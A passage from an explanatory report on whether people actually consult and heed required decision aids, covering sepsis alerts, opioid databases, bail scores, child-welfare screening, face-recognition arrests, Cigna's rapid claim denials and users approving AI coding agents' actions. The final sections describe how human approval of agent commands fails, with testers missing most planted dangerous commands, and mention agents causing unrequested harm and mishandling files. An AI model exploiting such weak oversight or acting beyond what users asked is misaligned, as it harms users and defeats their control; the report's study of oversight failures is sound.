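| Confirmed within three hours | 40 of 400 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| Not confirmed in time | 10 of 100 (10%) | 75 of 300 (25%) | 85 of 400 (21%) |

Patients whose alerts are confirmed quickly could die less often even if speed made no difference, because a third factor could affect both the response and the outcome. Researchers can correct for this confounding by comparing patients with similar signs, as the TREWS team tried to do, but only to the extent that the relevant factors are in the patients' records.

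Staff workload could have a similar effect. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a patient whose alert is answered late because the care team is overwhelmed. Having an overwhelmed team could harm the patient with or without an alert. The TREWS data partly support this, since clinicians were slower to answer when their unit had received many alerts in the previous day, though not when it had admitted many new patients. If staff hurry to the sickest patients, confounding can also make a quick response look less useful than it is.

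COMPOSER shows how misleading response data can be. Patients with sepsis received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor than when the nurse gave no answer. But they also received them about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered that there was no suspected infection, which can hardly have sped up treatment. The 13-hour difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the unanswered alerts probably involved different patients or busier staff, which would also explain much of the 20-hour difference.

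Boussina and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by comparing all patients with sepsis before and after COMPOSER's introduction, whatever the nurses answered. Mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, and their statistical model predicted 11.4% for the later period without the tool. More than half of the estimated reduction therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The prediction is reasonable, because the tool's first five months included winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. Still, the fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, and staff had received extra training on sepsis alerts.

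Randomised studies provide better evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two of them. In a US emergency department, an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent more days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 out of 28 compared with 22.5. Some of the improvement may be due to the pharmacist rather than the alert. At a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

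A third randomised study found no benefit. Scott and colleagues switched on a visible alert for septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, at different sites in a random order (*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, 2026). Patients received early treatment in 39.0% of cases with the alert and 38.9% without it.

The US and Thai studies each had fewer than 600 patients, too few to settle whether mortality changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 11.4% to 9.5%, researchers would need about 4,000 patients with sepsis in each group, and more if they randomised whole hospitals. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency care looked at real-world clinical outcomes.

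When randomisation isn't practical, researchers can compare patients just above an alert's threshold with patients just below it, who should be almost equally ill but don't set off the alert. Gallo and colleagues, in the same 2026 review as Scott's trial, used this method to study an alert that has a nurse and a doctor meet to discuss a patient who may be getting worse. Among patients near the threshold, the alert and meeting reduced escalations in care by 10.4 percentage points. This estimate doesn't show how much the alert would have achieved if staff had only had to click on it.

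## When the law requires a tool to be consulted, is it consulted?

A legal duty to consult a tool can make people consult it much more often, though not always, and they may still disagree with its output. After Kentucky required doctors to look up patients' drug histories before prescribing opioids, they did so for 56% of opioid prescriptions, up from 12%. Courts and child protection agencies can avoid skipped consultations by showing the score to whoever decides. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases that the software labelled "mandatory". A US rule on medical scans, which would have been enforced by withholding payment, never came fully into force.

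### Medicare's rule on scans

Medicare is the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. *Appropriate Use Criteria (AUC) Program for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging Services*, a notice from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, traces the scan rule to section 218(b) of the Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014. Congress wanted a larger share of advanced scans to be appropriate for the patient.

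Under the rule, doctors would have to consult appropriate use criteria before ordering a CT, MRI, PET or other nuclear medicine scan. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging, Rescinds Current Regulations* (2023) describes these criteria as evidence-based guidelines that help clinicians choose the scan most likely to benefit a particular patient. Doctors would consult them through software approved by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. According to the American College of Radiology (2023), the rule was an alternative to prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve a scan in advance.

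The American Medical Association's *Reporting appropriate use criteria in claims for Medicare patients* describes how compliance was checked. The doctor sent the order with the name of the software and its answer, and the practice or hospital that performed the scan turned these into codes on its claim for payment. Medicare would refuse to pay if the codes were missing, but a doctor could consult the software, reject its advice and still order a scan that Medicare would pay for.

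The penalty therefore fell on whoever performed the scan, while the doctor who had skipped the software faced no direct penalty. The law firm Reed Smith calls this "upside down logic" in *CMS Puts Final Nail in the Coffin of Medicare Advanced Diagnostic Imaging*. The arrangement had some merit, since a radiology practice could put pressure on the doctor by refusing orders that arrived without the information. But the practice would have had to turn patients away or chase a busy colleague to do it. The Act also called for CMS to use two years of data on doctors' ordering patterns to identify up to 5% of doctors as outliers each year.

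CMS began a testing period on 1 January 2020 and never applied the payment penalties, so claims from those years can't show how often doctors would have consulted the software if payment had depended on it. Nor do they reliably record voluntary consultation, because a missing code could mean that the doctor skipped the software or that somebody else failed to pass on the software's answer.

CMS paused the programme and withdrew its regulations from 1 January 2024. The Act required claims to be checked in real time, and CMS worried about wrongly refusing payment for scans. A summary by the American College of Radiology quotes CMS as having "exhausted all reasonable options" for making the programme work as the Act required. CMS could not find a workable way to verify consultation, so the pause is little evidence of whether doctors would have consulted the software or whether its advice was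 good.

CMS's page on the rule, *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, still describes it as paused and says that CMS no longer approves software for it. Some members of Congress want to revive it with the *Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission Act* (2025), a House bill known as the ROOT Act. The bill would change what information Medicare has to collect. It would also drop the real-time checks and have doctors attest that they had consulted the criteria, according to Reed Smith's *It Has Been a Long Road Toward Finding the Right Diagnostic Scan* (2025). In June 2026, Baugh's *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?* suggested that the revival could be part of wider reforms of how Medicare pays doctors. A bill with such reforms followed on 14 July and includes the ROOT Act, according to AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act*.

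An attestation would be easier for Medicare to process. But like the tick-box prompts in North Carolina, it would mean little unless someone checked a sample, in this case against the software's logs.

### Checking a patient's opioid history

Prescription drug monitoring programmes are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. A doctor can use one to see whether a patient is already getting opioids from several other doctors. The basic databases are simpler than most of the tools discussed so far because they provide only a history, which the doctor has to interpret.

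Few doctors used prescription drug monitoring databases when they had a choice. The PDMP Training and Technical Assistance Center (2020), which advises the states that run them, reports that on average about 20% of health care professionals had enrolled in or were using a programme, despite expensive publicity campaigns. Some states then made enrolment compulsory, but an enrolled doctor could still prescribe without looking anything up. Most states have since required doctors to search the database.

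Kentucky's law is the best studied. From July 2012, it required doctors to register with the state database and search it before prescribing most of the stronger opioids. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) reports how registrations and searches changed around that date. A separate measure compares searches with the opioid prescriptions written in the state between 2010 and 2018.

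| Measure in Kentucky | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribers registered with the database | 33% | about 95% |
| Searches per month | under 100,000 | over 350,000 |
| Opioid prescriptions with a search | 12% | 56% |
| The same, patients without recent opioid use | 3% | 25% |
| The same, pain management specialists | 31% | 72% |

Registration was nearly complete, but doctors skipped the search for almost half of prescriptions, so counting only registrations would have overstated compliance.

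Not all of the remaining 44% broke the law, because Kentucky exempts medical emergencies and prescriptions within 14 days of surgery or another invasive procedure. Many patients without recent opioid use were probably getting painkillers after an operation, so the 25% figure for them may considerably understate compliance. Doctors may also have been guessing which patients were safe and searching only for the others. Such selective use would defeat part of the tool's purpose, as it did when some clinicians at Penda opened AI Consult only for difficult cases. Doctors also did not search for every patient with a high-risk pattern of opioid use.

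Doctors can also comply by no longer prescribing opioids. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?* (Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, 2019) found that up to 40% of doctors who had prescribed few opioids stopped after the mandate. When these doctors drop out of the calculation, the search rate rises even if nobody searches more often. This can explain only a little of the increase. For the rate to rise from 12% to 56% without extra searches, opioid prescriptions would have had to fall by nearly 80%. In fact, searches more than tripled, and the doctors who continued to prescribe opioids gave them to about 16% fewer patients.

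Nothing stopped a Kentucky doctor from writing a prescription without searching the database, which was not yet part of the electronic records doctors used and required a separate login. The state could in principle find offenders later by comparing searches with the prescriptions that pharmacies reported. Reminders of the duty have a small effect. NASCSA's *Letter Intervention Ups Prescription Monitoring Program Engagement*, a notice from an association of state drug regulators, describes a study in which letters about a search mandate raised search rates by 4.5%, and letters that also included information on risky drug combinations raised them by 4.0%. The effects lasted at least eight months, but neither letter significantly changed how often doctors prescribed those combinations.

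### Did doctors prescribe less because of what they read?

The mandate clearly changed prescribing in Kentucky, where the share of patients who received an opioid after an emergency department visit fell by about 20%. Doctors might have found something worrying in the database, or decided that prescribing an opioid was not worth the trouble of logging in. Alpert and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using insurance records from 16 million US emergency visits.

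The researchers reasoned that a search can't reveal anything alarming about a patient who hasn't recently taken opioids, so if doctors prescribe less to such patients after the mandate, the cause must be something other than the information. Suppose that, among patients with back pain, prescribing falls by 4 percentage points for those with no opioid history and by 7 points for those with one. The researchers would attribute 4 points to the burden of searching, which doctors faced with both groups, and the other 3 to what the doctors learned. After comparing Kentucky with 34 states that had no mandate, they attributed 69% of the actual fall to the burden and 31% to the information.

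This calculation assumes that the burden deters doctors equally for both kinds of patient when the diagnosis is the same. The 69% it attributes to the burden may also include other effects of the law, such as doctors prescribing less because they fear the state is watching. Still, it is hard to see how anything in the database could explain the fall in prescribing to patients with no opioid history.

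The burden deterred doctors more for some conditions than for others. Among patients with no recent opioid use, prescribing fell substantially for conditions such as low back pain, where an opioid is usually inappropriate, but stayed the same for conditions such as fractures, where one is usually appropriate. Doctors seem to have been willing to log in when they thought the patient needed the drug. If so, making the search easier could weaken the part of the mandate that reduced prescribing most. The study had no measure of pain, so it couldn't show whether some patients went without relief they needed.

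There is also evidence that the information affected prescribing. In Kentucky, doctors who searched often reduced their prescribing to the riskiest patients over time, while doctors who searched rarely kept prescribing to them. The frequent searchers may simply have been more careful doctors. New York's mandate provides more direct evidence, because it affected the behaviour the databases are designed to reveal. *Impact of a prescription drug monitoring program use mandate* reports that, by the end of the study, cases of patients getting opioids from at least five prescribers were 58% less frequent than expected. Such cases were already rare, so this was a reduction of about 17 per 100,000 New York City residents.

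### A risk score read to the judge

In 2011, Kentucky introduced a law known as HB 463, which required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, the conditions for leaving jail before trial. The score measured the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes how a court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant and added up points for matters such as a previous failure to appear. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer gave the judge the risk level, usually by telephone and within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

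Under this procedure a judge could hardly avoid hearing the score, because the officer, not the judge, completed the consultation step. The court data do not record what the judge and officer discussed in each call, so near-universal consultation is an inference from the procedure. Judges had also heard the risk levels before HB 463 took effect that June, but the law now recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

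Before the recommendations began, judges released 32% of all defendants without money bail, although 90% were at low or moderate risk. The rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 to 20 percentage points when the recommendations began. Judges therefore probably still required money bail, or refused release, in about half of the cases where the law recommended release without it. In many of the cases where they agreed with the recommendation, they would have made the same decision without it.

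To estimate the recommendations' effect, Albright used high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the law made no recommendation about them. Among the other defendants, the law raised the rate of release without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about half. She found a similar relative effect when she compared defendants who scored just below 14 points with those who scored 14 or just above, after subtracting the difference between the two groups before June 2011.

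The judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation told them nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame. In her model, a judge compares two expected costs:

- release without money bail: chance of misconduct × blame for it
- money bail: chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost of detention

Suppose the chance of misconduct is 20% and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 30 units, so the expected loss from release is 6. If money bail keeps the defendant in jail half the time, and the judge counts jail as a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from money bail is 5, so the judge requires money. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. If that reduces the blame to 20 units, the expected loss from release falls to 4, and the judge releases the defendant without requiring money, even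 though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) provides some support for this. It draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, who used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from the institutions around them. But Albright's comparison does not rule out every explanation other than blame. Judges might have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made it, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason.

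The recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same risk score, so the gap between them widened. Most of this happened because judges who dealt with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. As a result, defendants with the same score were treated differently under the same law depending on where they were arrested. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places followed the recommendation less often because it gave them less political protection.

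### Virginia's score at sentencing

Virginia uses a risk score later, at sentencing. Its guidelines include a Nonviolent Risk Assessment, which identifies people convicted of nonviolent offences who might be suitable for an alternative to prison. The judge remains free to choose prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who examined both Kentucky and Virginia, stress that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

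Albright cites later work by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges could be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. She also cites it as evidence that judges' responses may depend on a defendant's age. A departure based on age need not mean that the judge ignored the score. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending will tend to count youth against them. A judge could accept that prediction in full and still give a young defendant a lighter sentence, because judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy.

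Judges may also lack a practical alternative to prison. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, consider a "treatment-resource hypothesis" about judges' use of the Virginia score. A judge who agrees that someone is a good candidate for treatment can't send them to a programme that is full or too far away. In the court's records, such a case would look as if the judge had rejected the score.

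### "Mandatory" investigations in Allegheny County

When someone calls Allegheny County's child protection hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped with this decision. It uses public records on the family, such as earlier contact with child welfare services, to estimate the chance of another report and the chance that the child will be placed outside the home. It shows the worker the higher of the two estimates as a score from 1 to 20.

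The software labels a case a "mandatory screen-in" if any child's score for placement outside the home is 18 or more. The label is a hard stop, because the worker then needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. It excluded reports that staff had no discretion over, such as those of sexual abuse.

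The software displayed a score for 92.5% of reports and withheld it when there was too little information. Workers didn't have to look the score up, so consultation was close to automatic. The county investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, so staff overrode the label in the other 34%. This figure counts only successful overrides. Supervisors may have refused other requests, and some workers may have investigated to avoid asking for an override.

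The tool did change which families the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores that earlier cases would have received. Workers had investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and the figure rose to 71% after the tool was introduced. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had staff for. There was no comparison group, but the rise came in the month the tool went live, and neither county policy nor the kinds of calls seem to have changed then.

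### When the displayed score was wrong

The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores. For example, it sometimes counted zero past events in a family's records when there had been several. Most of the errors were small, but some put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold. This let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare workers' decisions with both the score on the screen and the correct score.

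Workers investigated 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with the label. The 66% includes the mistaken cases, so the rate for correctly labeled cases must have been somewhat higher, and the difference between the two groups larger than nine points. Workers were therefore more likely to seek an override when the label was wrong, though they still investigated more than half of those families. What the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

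Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. The results largely supported their decisions, as the county went on to offer services to more than half of the families investigated in the higher-score group and 15% of those investigated in the other.

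Workers could have done this without noticing any error. They heard the call and could open the same family records the software had misread, so they may have formed their own view of the risk and given the score limited weight. They had also learned the job before they had the tool. Staff who have always worked with a score might be less able, or less inclined, to check the records themselves.

The effect of the mandatory label is harder to judge because workers investigated cases that should have had it about equally often whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as evidence that workers could identify high-risk families unaided. But if they could, it is unclear why they had investigated only 58% of such cases before they had the tool. The tool may have led them to examine records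 more closely in general, or there may have been too few badly mistaken scores to reveal a moderate effect of the label.

Differences between families in Allegheny were smaller than those between defendants in Kentucky's courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier version of Albright's study, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk levels more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny, investigation rates for cases that qualified as mandatory rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children. The rates had no apparent relationship with poverty in the family's neighbourhood.

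### Payment, software or nobody

These mandates differ in who has to do the work of consulting and in what happens to someone who skips it or disagrees.

| Mandate | How the information arrives | What enforces the mandate | Consultation | Agreement with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare scans | Doctor opens the software | Loss of payment for whoever performs the scan (never applied) | Unknown under penalties | Unknown under penalties |
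| Kentucky opioids | Doctor logs in to a database | Nothing at the time of prescribing | 56% of opioid prescriptions | No recommendation |
| Kentucky bail | Officer tells the judge | Judge must give a reason to disagree | Nearly all cases, by design | About half (estimate) |
| Allegheny hotline | Software displays the score | Supervisor must approve an override | 92.5% of reports had a score | 66% of cases labelled mandatory |

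Withholding payment would have been difficult for Medicare, which would have had to work out from a claim whether a doctor in another organisation had consulted the software. Allegheny could check more easily because its software displayed the score itself and could detect when a worker tried to close a labelled case. Kentucky's opioid law shows that a duty to consult a tool can have a large effect even when nothing blocks a doctor who ignores it. But the law came with a database that recorded searches, and a duty that left no record might have had less effect.

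A stricter procedure for disagreeing did not clearly lead to more agreement. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to reject a recommendation, and the recommendations changed 10 to 15 decisions in every 100. Allegheny's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, and investigations of the highest-risk cases rose by 13 in every 100. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the judges had already been hearing risk levels, while the workers received the score and the label together. The workers also started with a much higher rate of agreement, which left fewer decisions for the label to change.

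## Are required human checks carried out in policing, insurance and AI agents?

People skip or rush required checks in all three settings, but only the research on AI agents measures how often a check fails. At least 15 US police departments have arrested people based on a face-recognition match without independent evidence. Doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each automated denial they signed off on, according to internal records that journalists reviewed. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, people approving an AI agent's actions let through 86% of dangerous commands.

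Kentucky's judges and Allegheny's hotline workers had a score to consider along with other information about the case. People in these three settings receive something closer to a finished result, such as a name, a denial or a command ready to run, and their job is to stop it if it is wrong.

### Face-recognition matches

To use face recognition, police submit a picture of an unknown suspect, often a frame from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. If the suspect isn't in the database, even the closest match is somebody else. Match reports therefore often carry a warning that the result is a lead and not grounds for arrest, and many departments require officers to find other evidence first. The software can't enforce this rule because it can't detect whether a detective later checks an alibi.

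In January 2025, the Washington Post published an investigation into whether officers follow the rule. Its reporters reviewed documents from 23 police departments with detailed records of face-recognition use, according to an extract on the news site Slashdot. They found that 15 of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. The reporters write in their entry for the Online Journalism Awards that in most cases this broke the department's own policy.

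Some officers seem to have treated a resemblance as proof. The Post quotes two police reports in a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI. One report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and the other said the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief. Fortune (2025) adds that in most cases police also failed to gather basic information such as alibis, and ignored contradictory evidence.

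The Post counted at least eight people whom US police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. Police in St. Louis arrested one of them, Christopher Gatlin, in August 2021, although he had no apparent ties to the crime scene. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent more than 16 months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Another, Jason Vernau, spent three days in jail in Miami over a cheque fraud. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts at least 14 publicly known cases since 2019.

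### Why the known failures don't give a failure rate

The Post's findings are strong evidence that a written rule does not reliably make officers look for other evidence, but they don't show how often officers break the rule. Fifteen of the 23 departments (65%) skipped the check at least once, and a department that skipped it once in 200 arrests after a match would count the same as one that skipped it every time. The 23 departments were not a random sample, since the reporters could only examine those with detailed records. Departments that keep such records may be more careful than others, or they may use the software more.

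We also can't work out how often police skip the required check from the number of wrongful arrests. In a hypothetical example, police make 1,000 arrests after a match and skip the check in 300 of them. If 5% of those 300 matches are wrong, police arrest 15 innocent people. If a third of those cases become public, the public learns of five failures, although officers broke the rule 300 times. In the other 285 cases, the match was right, so no innocent person was arrested who could complain.

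Many mistakes probably stay hidden. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* describes an earlier investigation in which the Post obtained records of face-recognition use in more than 1,000 criminal investigations and found that people were not told the software had played a part in their arrest. Defendants who don't know about a match can't challenge it. Most departments also don't have to disclose that they use the software. Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) quotes the Post's warning that the eight cases "are probably a small sample of the problem".

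Some wrongful arrests may also happen after an officer has done a check that failed to catch the mistaken match. The software selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the match in a set of photographs could easily pick the same wrong person.

To estimate the rate, researchers would need a random sample of arrests that followed a match. They could then check each case file for independent evidence that police obtained before the arrest.

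### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna used software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to screen claims for certain tests and treatments. The software compared the codes on each claim with Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it considered each procedure necessary. If the codes didn't match the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for denial.

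Former Cigna doctors said they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one told the reporters. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims.

Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) complained of "recent media misrepresentations". In a longer statement, Cigna says that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review takes place after treatment, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match. It also says that PxDx pays 94% of claims automatically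 and does not involve AI.

The 94% figure is not an answer to the criticism, because the duty to review applies to claims that Cigna refuses. It also matters little whether PxDx counts as AI, because a doctor can skip a required check of a simple rule's output as easily as one of a machine-learning model's output.

### What time logs can show about a review

Each doctor handled too many claims to have reviewed many of them carefully, although an average of 1.2 seconds could include a few careful reviews among thousands of instant ones. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Working eight hours a day for 40 days and doing nothing else, that doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

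Such short times are harder to excuse at Cigna than in a hospital, where a doctor who closes an alert in two seconds may be repeating an earlier decision. A Cigna doctor would usually be deciding on the claim for the first time.

Time logs can't show how many of the denials were wrong. If a test is useless for a given diagnosis, opening the file would only confirm the denial. Muney defended PxDx on roughly these grounds, saying it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

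The patient's file did matter in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain. A $350 blood test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An independent reviewer then read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

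Neither one case nor the number of successful appeals can give an error rate. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The others may accept that the denial is right, or decide that a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble. As with drug alerts, experts would need to review a random sample of cases to estimate the error rate.

A proper review would also have removed much of the financial reason for denying the claims. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refused claim, less than an ordinary denial could cost to process. Cigna says the savings go to its clients, such as employers,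 and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead. According to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025), he found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a benefit plan in its members' interests. He dismissed their claim that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that they could amend it. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial)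 win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients lacked standing to complain about PxDx.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If they become public, they could establish how long doctors spent on each claim and what they saw on the screen. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

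### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a system that can act as well as give advice, for example by editing files or running commands on a computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked most users by default to approve such actions. A permission prompt shows the proposed action, and the agent can't carry it out until the user agrees.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of "approval fatigue", the equivalent of alert fatigue for these prompts.

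The approval rate is poor evidence of inattention, because most of the requests are probably harmless. For example, if 1,000 prompts included five dangerous commands and 25 others that the user had reason to refuse, a user who read everything would approve 97%. A user who refused the same 25 but missed four of the five dangerous commands would approve 97.4%.

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they consider some requests. But users might reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they often have no reason to refuse a routine command.

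### Testing people with a dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

The testers also did worse later in sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is close to a direct measurement of alert fatigue because it tracks how often people respond correctly. The evidence would be stronger if the timing of the command had been randomized, but Anthropic's post doesn't mention randomization. Without it, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been working faster or less carefully from the start.

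The test environment may have made people careless, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The result is strong evidence that people can miss an obviously dangerous command, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to developers protecting their own work.

Anthropic had a reason to publish these results, because the same post announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default. The post reported that this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It also reported that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test,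 because users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for riskier tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### More experience, fewer prompts

Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. The 97% approval rate covers only actions that triggered a prompt, so it leaves out much of the work that people supervise least closely.

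Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but users who no longer see prompts can object only by interrupting, so some increase would happen even if people supervised less. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

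The figures may not show how individual users change, either. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, provide evidence from outside the companies that sell agents. They surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. That sounds worse than it is, because the 64% includes anyone who often skips close review for just one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so developers apparently take more care when they can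 see that the stakes are higher.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote were only slightly less likely than other developers to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). Reviewing code and reviewing actions protect against different problems, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

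Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use might otherwise have explained it, because people who use agents heavily might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

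The survey relies on self-reports from developers who volunteered. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. The results are therefore better evidence that developers often approve without reading than of the exact rate.

Users who approve a request without close review are not necessarily careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) lists habit, fatigue and pressure to keep working as possible reasons for repeated approval. It warns companies not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as proof that the user wants the same decision in future.

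The prompt may also give users too little information to judge an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A command to run a script can look routine even when the script does something destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval to 80. Like the wrongful arrests, these are only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often a check fails. But they suggest that some users would have approved a harmful action even after reading the prompt carefully.

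### The oversight duty in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

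Of the three settings, only face recognition is clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes pricing and risk assessment for health insurance but not claims review, and it doesn't mention coding agents. A recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

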